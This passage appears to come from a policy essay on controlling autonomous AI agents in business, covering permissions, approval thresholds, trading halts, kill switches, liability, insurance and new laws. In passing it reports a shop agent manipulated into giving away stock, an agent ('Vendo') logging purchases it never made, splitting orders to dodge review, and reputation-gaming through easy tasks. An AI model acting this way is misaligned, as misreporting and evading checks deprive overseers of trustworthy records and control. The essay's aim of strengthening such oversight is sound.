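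When permissions expire automatically, an AI system cannot keep extra authority just because someone forgot to withdraw it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that each AI agent's human owner give it a signed digital credential that lets it act for a fixed period. The owner can also revoke the credential early.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when someone tricks an agent into misusing its powers. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that agents could have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo, but get access for high-stakes tasks only when they need it and only until the task is done. An agent that passes part of a job to another agent could pass on only the permissions for that part. For example, an ordering agent could let a freight agent book one lorry without giving it access to the company's bank account. Narrow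 permissions wouldn't have stopped reporters from talking Claudius into giving away its stock, because it needed permission to set prices in order to run the shop.

Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind would also apply stricter controls to irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database. Human approval is more practical when a firm reserves it for these actions and for large sums. If 30 of the distributor's 2,000 daily orders exceed $20,000, a manager can check them in an hour and a half. While those orders wait for approval, the firm could lose its place in the queue during a shortage. The software could also avoid review by splitting a $50,000 purchase into three smaller ones, so the threshold should apply to each supplier's total for the day.

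### Monitoring, halts and kill switches

Some faults stay within every limit, so a firm also has to watch the system while it runs. The monitor needs its own source of data. When the supplier switched from cases of six to cases of twelve, the ordering software's figures still looked normal, but a scale at the loading door would have shown twice the usual weight. Monitoring adds no delay until it raises an alarm, but it fails if nobody reads the alarms, as happened with Knight's 97 emails.

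An automatic halt takes effect even if nobody reads the warnings. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced "limit up-limit down" bands, in use since 2013. For most of the trading day, a large company's shares can trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes, so a share averaging $40 can't trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

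Trading halts can themselves distort prices. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall when the market opened triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its shares by buying one and selling the other, but they couldn't do this while trading in either was halted. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

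A more basic objection is the "magnet effect," which the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described in a 1994 model. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, which pushes the price towards the threshold. This seemed to happen in China in January 2016. New rules there stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall in the main index, and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The index hit both thresholds on the first day and again on the fourth, each time falling the last two percentage points within a few minutes of the pause ending. On the fourth day the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rules that night.

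Other factors were also pushing China's market down that week, and its two thresholds were unusually close together. The American thresholds for a market-wide halt are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the market reached the first threshold on four days but never reached the second. On one of those days, shares still closed 12 per cent down. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules. A halt gives people time to find errors and bring in buyers, but it can't prevent a fall that has a real cause.

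A firm also needs a way to stop its own software. EU law calls this "kill functionality." Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's trading rules that the UK copied into its law, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every market. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order, so it can stop one faulty program and leave the rest running. In *Kill functionality* (2017), a reply to a question about the rule, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, calls effective kill functionality essential for managing risk.

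A firm in trouble may be unable to use its own switch, so the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires markets to have one too, and to cancel a member's orders on request if the member can't. Neither switch would have undone Knight's losses, because its orders had already been executed. A shop that cancels its open orders must still deal with the lasagnes already on the lorry. Someone must also be willing to use the switch, which is difficult when the fault is uncertain and stopping will definitely cost money.

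### Undoing decisions and paying for mistakes

Reversing a decision corrects errors that every earlier control missed, but whoever relied on the decision bears the loss. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, which spared some sellers from losses but took purchases away from buyers who had done nothing wrong. A firm can reduce such losses by planning for reversal, for example by agreeing with a food supplier that the firm may cancel any order before noon. The supplier will probably charge for this, since it can't start cooking until noon.

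Reversing a deal can also be a breach of contract. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, caused its software to buy ether, a digital currency, for some customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the seller, a trading firm called B2C2, sued. Because programs had traded for both sides, Singapore's highest court considered what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the code. It found that he hadn't been trying to exploit a mistake, so it upheld the contracts and held Quoine liable.

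American law similarly binds firms to contracts made through their software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A company whose agent orders 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes will normally have to pay for them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied a similar principle to an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

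The company could try to recover its loss from the software supplier. The law firm Foley & Lardner warns in an article on Mondaq that standard contracts cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid and often exclude lost production. If the software costs $60,000 a year and a duplicated data feed makes it order $900,000 of unwanted stock, the customer may get back at most $60,000. The firm advises customers to negotiate a higher cap and to write the software's spending limits into the contract. A small café has little chance of getting such terms from a large AI company.

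EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software. These rules compensate individuals for injury and damage to their belongings, but they don't compensate businesses for surplus stock.

Anyone making a claim has to show what went wrong. A useful log records the data the system received, the version of the model, the limits in force and anyone who approved the decision. Keeping this log barely slows the system. But an agent's own account is poor evidence. Vendo, for example, recorded purchases it had never made. The log should therefore come from the payment and ordering systems. Even a tamper-proof log can contain false entries, because tamper-proofing only prevents later changes.

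Insurance can cover losses that contracts don't, provided that failures are mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million. If their failures are independent, the insurer pays out about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If all the firms rent the same model and it fails for everyone once a century, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion at once. Insurers may respond by refusing cover, and standard clauses that exclude generative AI from American liability policies became available in January 2026. They could also require order caps and logs before selling a policy, which would spread those controls without a law.

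### What the law asks of other businesses

Outside finance, lawmakers have mostly focused on decisions about people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires firms that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

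These duties were to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules, such as lifts.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that hire or dismiss workers, monitor their performance, or assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A system that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers is probably covered, but a rota based only on contracts and availability probably isn't. The list also includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it doesn't include food supply, ordinary stock ordering or product pricing. A wholesaler that supplied half a country's food could therefore automate all its orders without having to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14.

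California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act," on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If that person can't corroborate the result, the employer can't use it. The law doesn't define "primarily," so the courts will probably have to.

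Luna's dismissal of its San Francisco clerk might well have met this standard, since people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and could have checked it against the records of his late arrivals. The law requires more than a signature, which makes it harder for managers to approve recommendations without checking them. But a reviewer who sees only the data the system used may repeat its mistake. If a faulty clock had wrongly recorded the clerk as late, the records would still have supported his dismissal.

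CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs $50, the penalty alone makes skipping it unprofitable only when the chance of getting caught exceeds 10 per cent. A court can order other remedies too, but unions can agree to waive the law in a contract that meets certain conditions.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* says that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments. Under the law that passed, software that moves warehouse workers from one area to another needs no human review.

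### Keeping a way back

None of these laws requires a wholesaler to stay able to order by hand. Keeping all 40 of the distributor's former buyers would defeat the purpose of automation, but a smaller group may be enough. Suppose 300 of its 2,000 daily orders account for 80 per cent of sales. Six buyers could place those orders by hand at 50 each per day, so the firm would need to add four to the two it has left. When the software is working, the six could spend most of their time auditing it.

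A drill tests whether the plan would work. The distributor could switch off the software at one warehouse for a day every three months and have the buyers place its orders. They would soon find out which phone numbers no longer worked and which suppliers had stopped taking orders by phone. The practice would also help buyers keep the skills that Bainbridge worried would fade. The firm would lose some sales each time, and it could still be overconfident afterwards, because one warehouse can borrow staff from the others on a quiet day, whereas in a real outage every warehouse would need them at once.

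A firm with a second software supplier also needs to use that supplier's system regularly. If it sends 10 per cent of its orders through the second system every day, it will know that the system works and roughly how well. The firm has to pay for both systems and maintain instructions for each. Having a second system protects the firm better against an outage than against bad decisions, because both systems may make the same ones.

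Delegated decisions are easiest to reverse if the firm gives the system authority gradually. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, recommend that people check an agent's proposals at first and allow it more autonomy as it learns from their corrections. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software, but the advice is sensible. An agent trained this way also learns what dispatchers and buyers know but have never written down, which improves the agent but gives the firm one less reason to keep the dispatchers.

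A good record justifies only a limited increase in authority. After 300 orders without a serious error, the owner can be 95 per cent confident only that the serious error rate is below about 1 per cent. If those orders were all under $500, they are weak evidence of how the agent would handle one for $50,000. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. The owner should also be able to reduce the agent's authority. When a supplier replaces the model, the agent's record reflects the old model's performance, so it makes sense to return to the lower limits until the new model has built a good record of its own.

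### Rules for whole markets

Gieger and Metzger point out that companies with similar data and software might all rush to order from the same suppliers during a disruption. Even if each company's orders stayed within its own limits, the total could far exceed what the suppliers could deliver.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose separating the markets where AI agents trade with one another from the rest of the economy. Agents might use their own currency, for example, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money. A crash in the agent markets would then be less likely to spread to the wider economy. The separation cannot be complete, because a market with no connection to the human economy would be useless, and an agent that buys tomatoes has to pay a real grower. One company also cannot create the separation alone. Tomašev and colleagues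 call this a collective action problem and expect a largely open agent economy to emerge by default.

In these markets, oversight would have three levels. Automated systems would monitor every transaction and flag suspicious ones. A second set of systems would place temporary holds and collect evidence. Human experts would decide the difficult cases. This resembles a trading halt, in which a machine stops trading and people work out what happened.

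The holds could be expensive if they interrupt many honest purchases. Suppose agents make a million purchases a day, ten of them fraudulent. If the overseers catch nine of the ten but also flag one in every 1,000 honest purchases, they would interrupt about 1,000 honest purchases a day to stop nine fraudulent ones. The overseers might also have the same blind spots as the agents they monitor.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes another kind of instability, in which a task passes repeatedly from one failing agent to the next. Many such failures at once could overload the market. The paper suggests making agents wait before they can bid again and charging fees that rise each time a task changes hands. These measures would work rather like the longer forecasting average that stabilizes a supply chain, with the same drawback of slowing the response to a real emergency.

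These controls are all still proposals. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment system for AI agents, describes the delegation framework as conceptual and suggests a technical mechanism for each of its parts. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with small supervised trials, such as on a university campus's electricity grid or with a city's delivery vehicles.

### Which controls could survive competition

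A firm will usually keep a control that costs little and prevents its own losses, but it has less reason to keep one that costs money every day and mainly protects other people. The table applies this test to the main controls. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has measured how long each control lasts.

| Control | Everyday cost to the firm | Who benefits | Without a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
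| Budgets and order caps | Very small | Mostly the firm | Likely to survive, except where tiny delays matter |
| Logs | Small | The firm, and anyone it harms | Likely to survive, but the firm may keep them private |
| Approval of large orders | Some staff time and delay | Mostly the firm | Likely to survive, with thresholds that creep upwards |
| Spare buyers and drills | Wages and lost sales | The firm, its customers and suppliers | Likely to shrink after a few quiet years |
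| Market-wide halts | Missed trades | Everyone in the market | Unlikely to exist, because trading would move elsewhere |

Naked access, in which brokers let customers trade without pre-trade checks, shows how strong the pressure to drop a control can be. These checks are among the cheapest controls and protect the broker's own money, yet brokers skipped them on more than a third of trading because customers wanted speed. Once the SEC required the checks of every broker, none could win customers by dropping them. But in 2026 FINRA was still reporting brokers without reasonable limits.

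Breaking a rule also has to cost a company more than following it. In the earlier example of two delivery companies, each earned 10 more by skipping its board's reviews, whatever the other did. A fine of just over 10 would make skipping them unprofitable if the regulator caught every violation. If it caught one in 20, the fine would have to exceed 200, which is twice what a company earns when both obey. Inspectors can test an order cap in minutes by submitting an order that is too large, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a board understood the plans it approved.
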